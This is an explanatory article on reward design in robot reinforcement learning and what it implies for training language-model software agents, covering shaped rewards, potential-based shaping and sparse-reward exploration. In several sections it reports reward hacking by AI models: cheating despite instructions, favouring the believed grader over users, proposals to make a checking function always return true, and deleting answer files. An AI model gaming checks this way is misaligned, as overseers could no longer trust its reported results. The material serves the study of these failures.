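# What reward design failures in robotics reveal about specifying goals for software agents

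## How does a reward tell a robot or a software agent what to do?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have long used it to teach robots to walk, grasp and fly. More recently, AI companies have used it to turn language models into software agents, which write code, call tools and operate a computer or browser to finish a task. In both fields, designers have to express a goal as a score, and machines have earned high scores without doing what the designers wanted. Robotics has the longer record of such failures. How much of that record applies to software agents depends partly on how each kind of system gets its goals.

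### An arm and two bricks

At the AI laboratory DeepMind, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The arm has six joints and three fingers. Twenty times a second, a neural network receives the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the positions of the two bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. It then outputs nine velocities, one for each joint and finger. This network is the *policy*, the learned rule an agent uses to choose its next action. One attempt at the task, called an *episode*, lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and a recorded attempt is called a *rollout*.

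The *reward function* is the formula or program that scores what the agent does during training. In the simplest version, Popov and colleagues gave the arm 1 at every step at which the bricks were stacked and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, rₜ for the reward at step t, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more. Ignoring the discount, an arm that completes the stack after two seconds and lets it stand receives 1 on each of the remaining 110 steps, for a return of 110, while an arm that never stacks the bricks gets 0. The policy never receives the word "stack". If two policies earn the same return, training does not favor either, however different they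 look to a person watching.

A reward that comes only when the task is achieved is called a *sparse reward*. It describes the goal well in this case, but the algorithm has nothing to learn from until the arm stacks the bricks by accident, which practically never happens when it moves at random. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents on the sparse reward and saw no progress on the full task. They then tried *dense rewards*, which are given at many steps along the way: 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least three centimetres above the table, 1 for the finished stack, and smoothly rising amounts in between. Adding rewards for progress or good form to make a task easier to learn is called *reward shaping*. The arm learned to stack with the full set of these rewards, but with some earlier versions it had learned to flip the brick over, or to keep hold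 of it and never stack.

### Why robots practise in simulators

Learning the full task took a little under ten million steps. A single real arm would need almost six days of uninterrupted motion to do that, with someone there to put the bricks back. This is the main reason most robot learning happens in simulators. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that a half-trained policy can do no physical damage in a simulator, that researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, and that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. Moving the physics calculations onto graphics chips cut training times from days to hours, according to *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper presenting a simulation framework built on the chipmaker NVIDIA's software. However, a policy that does well in simulation may do worse on a real robot because of the *reality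 gap*, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one.

### How a language model becomes a software agent

The brick-stacking network started from random numbers, but a software agent starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Before reinforcement learning begins, it therefore already has a working knowledge of programming languages, how people phrase requests, and what software tests usually look like. Developers often also train it to imitate recorded solutions.

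The reinforcement learning that follows uses the same mathematics as the arm. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the expected return with practically the same formula. Here the policy is the language model. Its actions are the text it writes, including commands to tools, and its observations are what comes back, such as a program's output or the contents of a web page. A *training environment* supplies the files, the tools, sometimes simulated users, and a way of scoring. Developers build these environments for much the same reasons that roboticists build simulators. Practice on live systems is expensive and risky, may expose private data, and can't be restarted cleanly after a mistake.

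The score usually comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the result is a success. For a coding task, the verifier may be a set of software tests. When no program can check the result, as with the tone of an answer, developers use a *learned reward model*, a neural network trained to score behaviour. The training data is often human judgements of which of two answers is better.

One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows how a verdict changes the policy. The model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then compares the reward rᵢ of each attempt with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

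Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

(In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a bug and two attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on how an attempt passed, so if one of the two repaired the bug and the other only wrote in the answers that the tests look for, both still get +1.73.

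| | Brick-stacking arm (Popov and colleagues) | Software agent (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Neural network, untrained at the start | Pretrained language model |
| Observations | Joint angles, brick positions | Requests, program output, web pages |
| Actions | Nine velocities | Text, including code and tool calls |
| Reward | Hand-written formula | Verifier or learned reward model |
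| Place of practice | Physics simulator | Training environment |

### Two routes for a goal

A software agent gets its goals from two sources. Reward during training shapes its general tendencies, and in use a person types a request, usually on top of standing instructions from the developer. Most of the robot policies in the older cases had only the reward. Once trained, the brick-stacking arm stacks bricks even if its owner wants something else. An instruction gives people a second chance to explain what they mean, and it can include conditions that are hard to write as a formula, such as fixing a bug without touching the tests.

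The two routes can also conflict. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints a small 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gave a model a task that it could cheat on and varied the wording of the prompt. The model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 80% again when METR added "Please do not cheat". It cheated in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and in 70% when asked not to "reward hack". The table gives no sample sizes, so the differences between the wordings may be chance, but the model cheated in most attempts with every one of them.

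Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to believe that its grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. The model mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, and more so as training progressed. Both results come from models of the 2025 generation. They show that a plain instruction may fail to override what a model has learned from reward, though instructions still have some use. Older robotics work provides little evidence about this conflict, because those robots had no instructions to follow.

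### Reward hacking and where it comes from

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. DeepMind's researchers prefer the term *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that literally satisfies an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification.

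Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, since a learning algorithm that finds a loophole is doing what its makers built it to do. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They place such moves and the flipped brick on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. They also argue that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole and settle on something close to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds it. A reward function that has worked for years can therefore fail once the algorithm improves.

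Their post goes through several causes, from badly designed shaping to bugs in simulators. These come down to three sources.

A reward formula can be wrong, so that even when it is computed exactly as written, it ranks bad behaviour above good. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of a list that Krakovna compiled, includes a simulated pancake-making robot that learned to throw the pancake as high as possible because its reward grew with the time the pancake spent off the ground. Reward models, which are learned rather than written by hand, can fail in a similar way. OpenAI trained one to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality. As Rogero recounts, it scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

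Another source of failure is a wrong assumption about the environment. The reward formula might have worked if the environment had behaved as the designer assumed. In the standard robot cases, the simulated physics is faulty, which lets a walker, for example, hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Designers can also be wrong about the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system for managing road traffic. Its designers might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable agent might find one. Designers seldom state such assumptions, usually because they never thought about them.

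The remaining source is an agent able to alter its own score, which DeepMind's researchers call reward tampering. Every reward exists somewhere physically, as a file on a computer or a preference in a person's head, and an agent that can reach it may change it instead of doing the task. A robot arm inside a sealed simulator can't do this, but a software agent often can, because its grader consists of files and programs like those it works on. An early case on the list, from 2013, is GenProg, a system that repaired programs by simulated evolution and earned its score by matching a file of correct outputs. It found a solution that deleted the file and printed nothing. Rogero quotes the recorded reasoning of OpenAI models during training, in which one model proposes making a checking function always return true.

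These categories overlap. When GenProg deleted the answer file, it also exploited the assumption that the file would stay where it was. Still, the categories match the three challenges that Krakovna and colleagues list at the end of their article: how to capture the human concept of a task in a reward function, how to avoid mistaken assumptions about the domain (or build agents that correct them instead of exploiting them), and how to prevent tampering. In 2020 they called the problem far from solved. Rogero, writing in September 2026, knows of no solution that keeps working as capabilities grow.

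### Anecdotes and experiments

Krakovna published her list in April 2018 with 30 examples drawn from several older lists, and invited further submissions through a public form. The list had grown to around 60 by the time of the 2020 post. The public copy, whose newest entry dates from 2021, has 62. Most involve simulated creatures, robots or agents that play video games. Only one involves a language model, which produced obscene text after a coding error reversed the sign of its reward. Later additions included Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users. Readers objected that nobody could call this specification gaming without knowing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Since late 2024, many of the new cases have involved language models that reason at length before acting.

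People chose these examples because they were striking. Fourteen of the 62 come via *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), whose organisers asked for anecdotes on research mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they called a "greatest hits" collection. One entry on the list relies on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner, and another on a comment in an online forum. A single genuine case proves that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which the robot did the task as intended. It also rarely isolates the cause.

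The brick-stacking paper contains both kinds of evidence. Popov and colleagues compared four reward functions, trained ten agents for each condition, and plotted the best, worst and average results. The plots show that changing the reward changed what the arm learned. The failures that made the paper famous among safety researchers appear only in one sentence and part of a video. Popov and colleagues do not report how many agents flipped the brick or how many versions of the reward they tried.

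Reward failures are easier to count in software agents, because their rollouts are text that people or other models can search. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming problems. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude looked up a known solution instead of working one out. That rate covers one model on one test and depends on the auditing model's judgment. Tests disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. In Rogero's comparison, Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same trend, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, while another benchmark, SpecBench, showed that more capable models cheat less. The tests use different tasks and definitions of cheating, and either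 difference could explain the disagreement.

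## Why can a reward meant as a hint change what a robot learns?

Designers intend the extra rewards in a shaped reward function as hints, but the training algorithm optimises for them in the same way as the reward for the task. If a policy can collect more reward from the hints than from finishing the task, training will favour that policy.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal at the same time. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres "around the starting point".

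A hypothetical example shows why circling was rewarded. Suppose the bicycle earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. Each lap of a circle 60 metres across brings it 60 metres closer, earning 60 points, and then takes it 60 metres away again. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. The circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap and keeps earning. A 1,000-point bonus for arriving would only delay this until the 34th lap.

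A lap of the circle is about 188 metres long, so the bicycle earns roughly one point for every three metres it rides, compared with one point per metre on the straight route. Circling earns more in total only because the rewards stop when the bicycle arrives. With a short enough episode, or a heavy enough discount on later rewards, the straight route would score higher.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) retell the story with the bicycle circling the goal at varying distances, whereas in the original account it circles the starting point. The location matters because a bicycle riding in a perfect circle around the goal never gets closer to it and would earn no reward.

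### Payments that cancel out

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for every metre it loses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair is safe. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the designer adds this shaping term to the ordinary reward:

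F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. For any potential the designer chooses, adding the shaping term does not change which policies are optimal.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1, so that later rewards count as much as early ones. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the shaping terms add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

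Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. A lap ends where it began, so its hints add up to zero. The bicycle gains 60 points on one half of the circle and loses them on the other. Every route that reaches the goal gets the same 1,000 points from the hints, however long or winding it is, so the hints can't make one route better than another.

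Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each move, forward or backward, loses 1 point, except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. One designer adds 3 points for every forward move before the last. Another gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, so that each forward move before the last adds 3 points and each backward move subtracts 3.

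| Reward | Direct ride from the first position | Each extra move forward and back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | −2 |
| With 3 points per forward move | 106 | +1 |
| With potentials | 106 | −2 |

Both shaped rewards give the same total for a direct ride. They differ only when the bicycle turns back, because every detour increases the total under the first scheme and reduces it under the second.

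The proof for any discount factor takes only a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. If R is the ordinary reward and E an average over the states that may follow, then

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

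Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The middle terms are the shaping reward F, so this is the same equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the same relation holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. When γ = 1, the proof also requires that every attempt eventually end in a final state, after which there is no further reward.

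The proof depends on the factor γ in the formula. If the training algorithm discounts later rewards and the designer leaves γ out, using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward, the agent receives F plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward is 1% of the potential, and the agent keeps receiving it for as long as it stays in a promising state.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to a reward function, other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that were not potential-based.

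### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never find. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state would be the highest return available from it. An agent with this potential would only have to look one step ahead. But a designer who could calculate it would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate it.

One of Ng and colleagues' experiments used a grid in which every step costs 1 point and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Their estimate was minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before it went to the goal. There, one estimate was

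Φ(s) = −t (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t a guess at the number of steps needed to get to the goal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and each flag raises it by 10. The agent gets those 10 points once per flag, however long it lingers afterwards.

A poor estimate doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can slow learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potential. The potential therefore works as an initial guess, so the agent has less to learn if the guess is good and must first unlearn it if it is bad.

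In a review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) separates whether shaping preserves the solution from whether it makes the task easier to learn. The first question has well-established answers, but theory on the second is much more limited. The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, while many current systems revise their hints during training. Later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing hints interact with neural networks and with stores of old experience. The guarantee also covers only rewards that a designer adds to a task reward. When developers replace the task reward, for example with a reward model learned from human feedback, the guarantee does not apply unless they can show how the new reward relates to the original.

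A wrong task reward stays wrong, too. If the unshaped reward makes the wrong policy optimal, potential-based shaping leaves that policy optimal.

### Brick stacking, with and without hints

The reward for the brick-stacking arm was not potential-based. Popov and colleagues rewarded the arm at every step according to the most advanced stage it had reached. In the full version, the reward also rose smoothly between stages, from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the arm carried it towards its place on the other brick. They introduced the parts of the reward step by step.

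| Reward function | Payments per step | What the arms learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for the stack | No progress |
| Grasp | Also 0.25 for lifting | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Also 0.125 for reaching | To grasp much sooner, but nothing further |
| Full | Also the smooth payments | To stack |

The comparison is good evidence that hints can be necessary. An arm with a reward for reaching learned to grasp sooner, but without the smooth rewards, learning stopped at grasping. In a separate experiment, Popov and colleagues succeeded with the sparse reward alone by starting attempts partway through the task. They still call for great care with shaping because they ran into three unexpected failures while designing these rewards.

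In one of them, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasping reward depends only on whether the brick is at least three centimetres above the table, so a grip that makes stacking impossible gets the same reward as a good one.

In another, the arm held on to the brick and refused to stack it. Popov and colleagues explain that the payment for grasping stopped before the payment for stacking began. An illustrative sum shows how much such a gap can matter. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and that stacking it takes 20 steps during which the arm earns nothing. If it keeps holding, it earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. If it tries and succeeds, it earns 1 on each of the 80 remaining steps. If it tries and fails, assume that it gets nothing. With a probability of success p, trying is better only if

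80p > 25

or when success is likelier than about 31%. A half-trained arm may be far below that. Holding on is then the better choice for it, and as long as it holds on, it doesn't get the practice that would improve its chances. The threshold also rises as time runs out. With 30 steps left it is 75%.

This failure differs from the bicycle's. Under the bicycle's reward, circling really was better than riding to the goal. The hints did not change the best policy for a skilled arm, which is still to stack, since holding the brick for a whole episode scores at most 37.5 points and an early stack scores well over 100. But they rewarded holding enough that the arm could settle on it before learning to stack. The full reward gives even more for holding, up to 0.5 per step, yet it was the version that worked, presumably because its smooth rewards draw the brick so close to its place that few steps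 remain in which to fail.

The remaining failure, in which the arm flipped the brick over, became famous through the 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues. The post describes a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face, meaning the face at the bottom when the brick is the right way up. A co-author later clarified that the arm got a fixed bonus once that face was more than three centimetres up, though readers of the post could easily conclude that more height meant more reward. The fixed bonus also explains why the arm didn't go on to place the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have been harder and earned no more reward.

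Popov and colleagues blame the failure on a wrong reference point on the brick. They intended the height test to be one that only an arm holding the brick could pass, and it is when height is measured from a suitable point. When height is measured from the underside, a brick lying upside down also passes. The version that worked gave the same bonus for a grasp, so the mistake was in the measurement.

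Potentials would have made all three stopping places less attractive. Suppose the arm gets 0.25 once when it lifts the brick and loses 0.25 when it lets go. In the example with 100 steps left, holding on then earns nothing more, while trying to stack the brick loses 0.25 but may earn 80. Trying is the better choice if the chance of success is above about 0.3%. If the arm also has to give back the 0.25 when time runs out, as the theorem strictly requires, any chance of success is enough. Flipping the brick would likewise earn 0.25 once instead of at every step. The arm still might not have learned to stack, because it would have had to come across a successful stack during training.

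### When a stepping stone pays too well

Marklund and colleagues ask how large a hint has to be before it does serious damage. In their simplest example, an agent moves between a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. Leaving the waiting state takes a long time, say 100 steps on average. The agent loses 1 point for every step it spends on the stepping stone. Reaching the goal earns it a large reward, say 100 points, and sends it back to the waiting state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, which earns about 0.97 points per step.

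Now suppose a designer knows that the way to the goal leads over the stepping stone, and so gives the agent 5 points, one twentieth of the goal's reward, for being on it. Under this mistaken reward, going round earns about 1.03 points per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5, so the agent stays. Under the true reward, staying loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result in this task.

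According to Marklund and colleagues, two features make a task this sensitive. The agent can't often return to the states with high reward, and it can easily stay in or return to states that are useful on the way but worth little in themselves. The bicycle's task had both, because arriving ended the ride but the bicycle could repeat the approach repeatedly before then. The arm's task lacks the first feature, since the arm receives reward at every remaining step once the stack is finished, so a skilled arm still does best by stacking. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but expect it to hold in more complicated tasks with the same features.

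A hint of this kind can also enter a learned reward model unintentionally. When people choose between two short segments of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position, even if nothing valuable has happened yet. The usual training method assumes they judge only what happened within each segment, so the reward model learns to reward good positions. Under simplified assumptions about how people choose, Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons of single steps learns only the value of positions. They point to an older experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. An agent trained with a learned reward model climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

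### What recent work on shaping recommends

In a textbook passage quoted by Marklund and colleagues, Sutton and Barto advise keeping knowledge about *how* to do a task out of the reward. Roboticists often can't follow this advice in practice, as the sparse reward for brick stacking shows. Recent designs are instead meant to limit how much reward an agent can get from hints.

*Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) closely follows the theorem in its reward design. In this benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to set up a ladder, climb it, change a light bulb and put the old bulb in a crate. The potential for each part of the job is the share of the original distance that the robot has covered, from 0 to 1. The robot gains reward when it approaches the target, loses reward when it retreats, and gets nothing for holding its position. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the difference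 between the final and starting potentials.

For a separate climbing task, Bushuyeu and colleagues instead reward the robot each time it reaches a new record height. This also prevents endless laps, because climbing the same rungs again adds no reward. They say the rule would be wrong for the crate because a robot could carry the bulb almost all the way, drop it, and keep nearly all the reward. The main benchmark's formula leaves out γ, so it matches the theorem exactly only when the training algorithm doesn't discount. The formula is also untested for training robots. None of the three automatic baselines that Bushuyeu and colleagues report had trained on this reward, and none completed any part of the job.

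Their robot receives each completion bonus only once. They argue that if it received the bonus at every step, it would earn more reward by sitting beside a correctly fitted bulb until time ran out than by finishing the job and ending the episode.

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, do the reverse with a real two-wheeled robot that they trained in simulation. While riding, the robot earns up to 1 point per step for forward speed and 0.2 for staying on the trail. Once it stands still in the final zone, it earns up to 5.2 points per step. The two designs are compatible because the bicycle robot's episodes have a fixed length and do not end on arrival. In a 400-step episode, the robot can earn up to 1,280 points if it arrives after 200 steps, 880 if it arrives after 300, and 480 if it rides until the end. It therefore learns to hurry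 without an explicit reward for saving time.

The forward-speed reward has much the same loophole as the 1998 reward. It depends on speed in whatever direction the robot is facing, so a robot riding in circles on the trail could earn all of it. To counter this, Jenelten and colleagues rely on a reward more than four times as large in the final zone. They acknowledge that this incentive is weak from far away. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1% of its value, so at that distance the speed reward has to guide the robot. They close other loopholes by changing the course. Riding into a forbidden zone ends the episode, which rules out shortcuts, and a beam placed in a gap forces the robot to jump instead of rolling through. The finished robot rode a kilometre-long mountain-bike trail in Zurich at an average of 3.26 metres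 per second.

Some researchers now have language models write reward functions. *RDA* (2026) describes one such system, whose prompt contains similar advice: reward continuous progress, keep each component between 0 and 1, and give a large one-time reward for success. Keeping a component between 0 and 1 limits the reward it gives per step, but not its total over an episode, so even a success bonus of 100 can be too small. A robot that earns 0.9 per step for hovering next to the goal collects 135 points in 150 steps. If success ends the episode, the robot would lose points by finishing early.

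## Do software agents need hints in order to explore?

Roboticists accept the risks of shaping because a robot that moves at random almost never completes a long task. If a task has six stages and a random policy gets through each stage one time in ten, it completes all six once in a million attempts, and it learns nothing from a sparse reward on the rest. If it starts with five stages already done, it succeeds one time in ten. Once it masters the last stage, it can start one stage earlier, and so on back to the beginning.

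The brick-stacking arm shows how much task length matters. When Popov and colleagues split the task in two, the sparse reward that had failed on the whole task was enough for each half. With their most efficient settings, the first arms learned to stack a brick already in the gripper after 200,000 steps, and to lift one from the table after 300,000.

### Starting partway through

Popov and colleagues then changed where the arm started instead of what it was rewarded for. In one version, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with a brick already in the gripper. The sparse reward still failed. With an added reward for grasping, some arms learned the full task, which none had done with that reward from the ordinary start.

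The other version used a controller that could already stack. The controller performed the task for a random number of steps, from one to the number it usually needed, and then the learning arm took over. With only the sparse reward, every arm learned to stack reliably within a million steps, about a tenth of what the full set of shaping rewards had required. In tests, the arms stacked reliably starting with both bricks on the table.

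A starting position earns no reward, so the arm can't collect reward from it repeatedly, as it can from a badly designed hint. But this method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task.

Pretraining may give a language model a similar advantage. Although the model starts each task from the beginning, its first attempts already look something like a programmer's, so some may succeed by luck. If so, developers should be able to reward only the final result.

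### Learning from the final answer

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model, R1-Zero, could be trained successfully without first imitating worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), simple rules rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for fear of reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had also tried rewarding intermediate steps, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained its successor on thousands of example solutions, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.

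Training of this kind typically scores each attempt at a problem against the average of its group. If all the attempts fail, none is better than average, and the problem contributes nothing. The same happens if all of them succeed. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
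|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts by a model that could run code. Four attempts reached the text limit without running any code, and a fifth reached it after a single failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, but had chosen a faulty algorithm. All eight attempts scored zero, although a teacher would have different advice for each kind of failure.

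*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints with a larger share of problems with no correct attempt tended to perform worse (r = −0.86). This correlation doesn't prove that such problems hold a model back, because a weaker model also fails more often.

### How good a start is pretraining?

In a small test in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model had to press coloured buttons in the right order, and its success depended heavily on what that order was. With the code green-blue-red, it succeeded in 60% of its first attempts, and training raised this to 100% within eight updates. With red-red-green, none of its 256 attempts succeeded and it learned nothing. If red, green and blue are the only colours, the model's habits made it explore worse than chance on this code, because random presses would almost certainly have found the right one of the 27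 possible codes within 256 attempts.

Longer tasks give mixed results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses TravelPlanner, in which an agent searches for things such as flights and hotels, then writes an itinerary that meets a budget and other conditions. Before any extra training, models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters succeeded in 0%, 0% and 0.1% of cases. Wu and colleagues therefore trained them to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, which raised the rates to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%, before starting reinforcement learning. The stronger model served much the same purpose as the ready-made controller in the brick experiment.

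*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no imitation. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday applications, and rewarded an attempt only if it passed every test. The model completed 22.8% of the standard test tasks before training and 79.5% afterwards. There were only 90 training tasks, but the model attempted each one 32 times per round, making about 259,000 attempts over 90 rounds.

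With 8 attempts per task instead of 32, the result was 16.4 points lower. Partial credit for passing some of the tests, which is a kind of hint, lowered it by 1.8 points. Pu and colleagues conclude that developers have used hints to make up for too few attempts. However, they ran each variant only once, and the version with 8 attempts also got a quarter of the practice. Adding attempts also becomes impractical when success is rare enough. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group would need about 1,600 attempts for an 80% chance of containing a success.

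For such problems, some researchers have returned to starting partway through. *POPE* (2026) has a model continue from the opening of an expert's solution. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length of the opening during training so that about half of the attempts succeed, then phases it out. A success rate of one half maximizes the variance of rewards within a group of attempts, which is p(1 − p) when rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of attempts succeed. On hard mathematics problems, the smallest model reached more than double the accuracy it did with ordinary training that used the same amount of computation. The advantage was smaller for larger models. Mathematical solutions suit this method because they are plain text. With a software agent, developers would also have to recreate the state of the files and programs at that point in the task.

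### Rewards for progress

When a task takes many tool calls, developers often go back to rewarding individual steps. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) gives the usual reason, that very few attempts earn the final reward. Its developers picked tasks with a known correct sequence of tool calls and rewarded the model for each correct call.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate scheme in *TEV*. They generate a complete, correct answer first and then damage the files that the agent will receive. Because they know what the files should look like at every stage of the repair, a program can score the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after each turn. They tested this on 192 attempts to rebuild a shop's database, half of them by a model that had already had this training. No attempt earned the final reward, including one in which the agent built a complete database but never submitted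 it. However, the progress scores differed within every group of eight attempts, so a model could still have learned from them in training.

Hu and colleagues start from potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential, but deliberately break the rule that makes it safe. If the agent had to give back its progress reward at the end, a group of failures would again have identical rewards and teach nothing. They therefore let it keep a quarter of its final progress score:

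R = S + 0.25 Φ

where S is 1 for a correct submission and 0 otherwise, and Φ is the progress at the end. A success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success.

A policy that fails more often can still earn a higher average reward. Suppose one policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and almost finishes the rest. Its average reward is close to 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.35. Another policy succeeds in 20% of attempts but makes no progress in the others, so it averages 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25. Training would favor the first. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, which is usually the case on tasks where hardly any attempt succeeds.

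On 18 long computing and mathematics tasks, training with progress rewards raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score from 25% to 29%, while training without them left it at 25%. Given five tries at each task, the model fully solved two tasks with progress rewards and one without. This is weak evidence that progress rewards help, but it fits the prediction that a final reward alone would teach the model very little here.

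Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent did worse with step rewards than with a final reward. In *ToolOPD* (2026), an agent on the ALFWorld benchmark did far better when a teacher model guided its individual actions.

| Task | Final result only | With hints | Kind of hint |
|---|---|---|---|
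| 18 long computing tasks | 25% (average score) | 29% | Progress |
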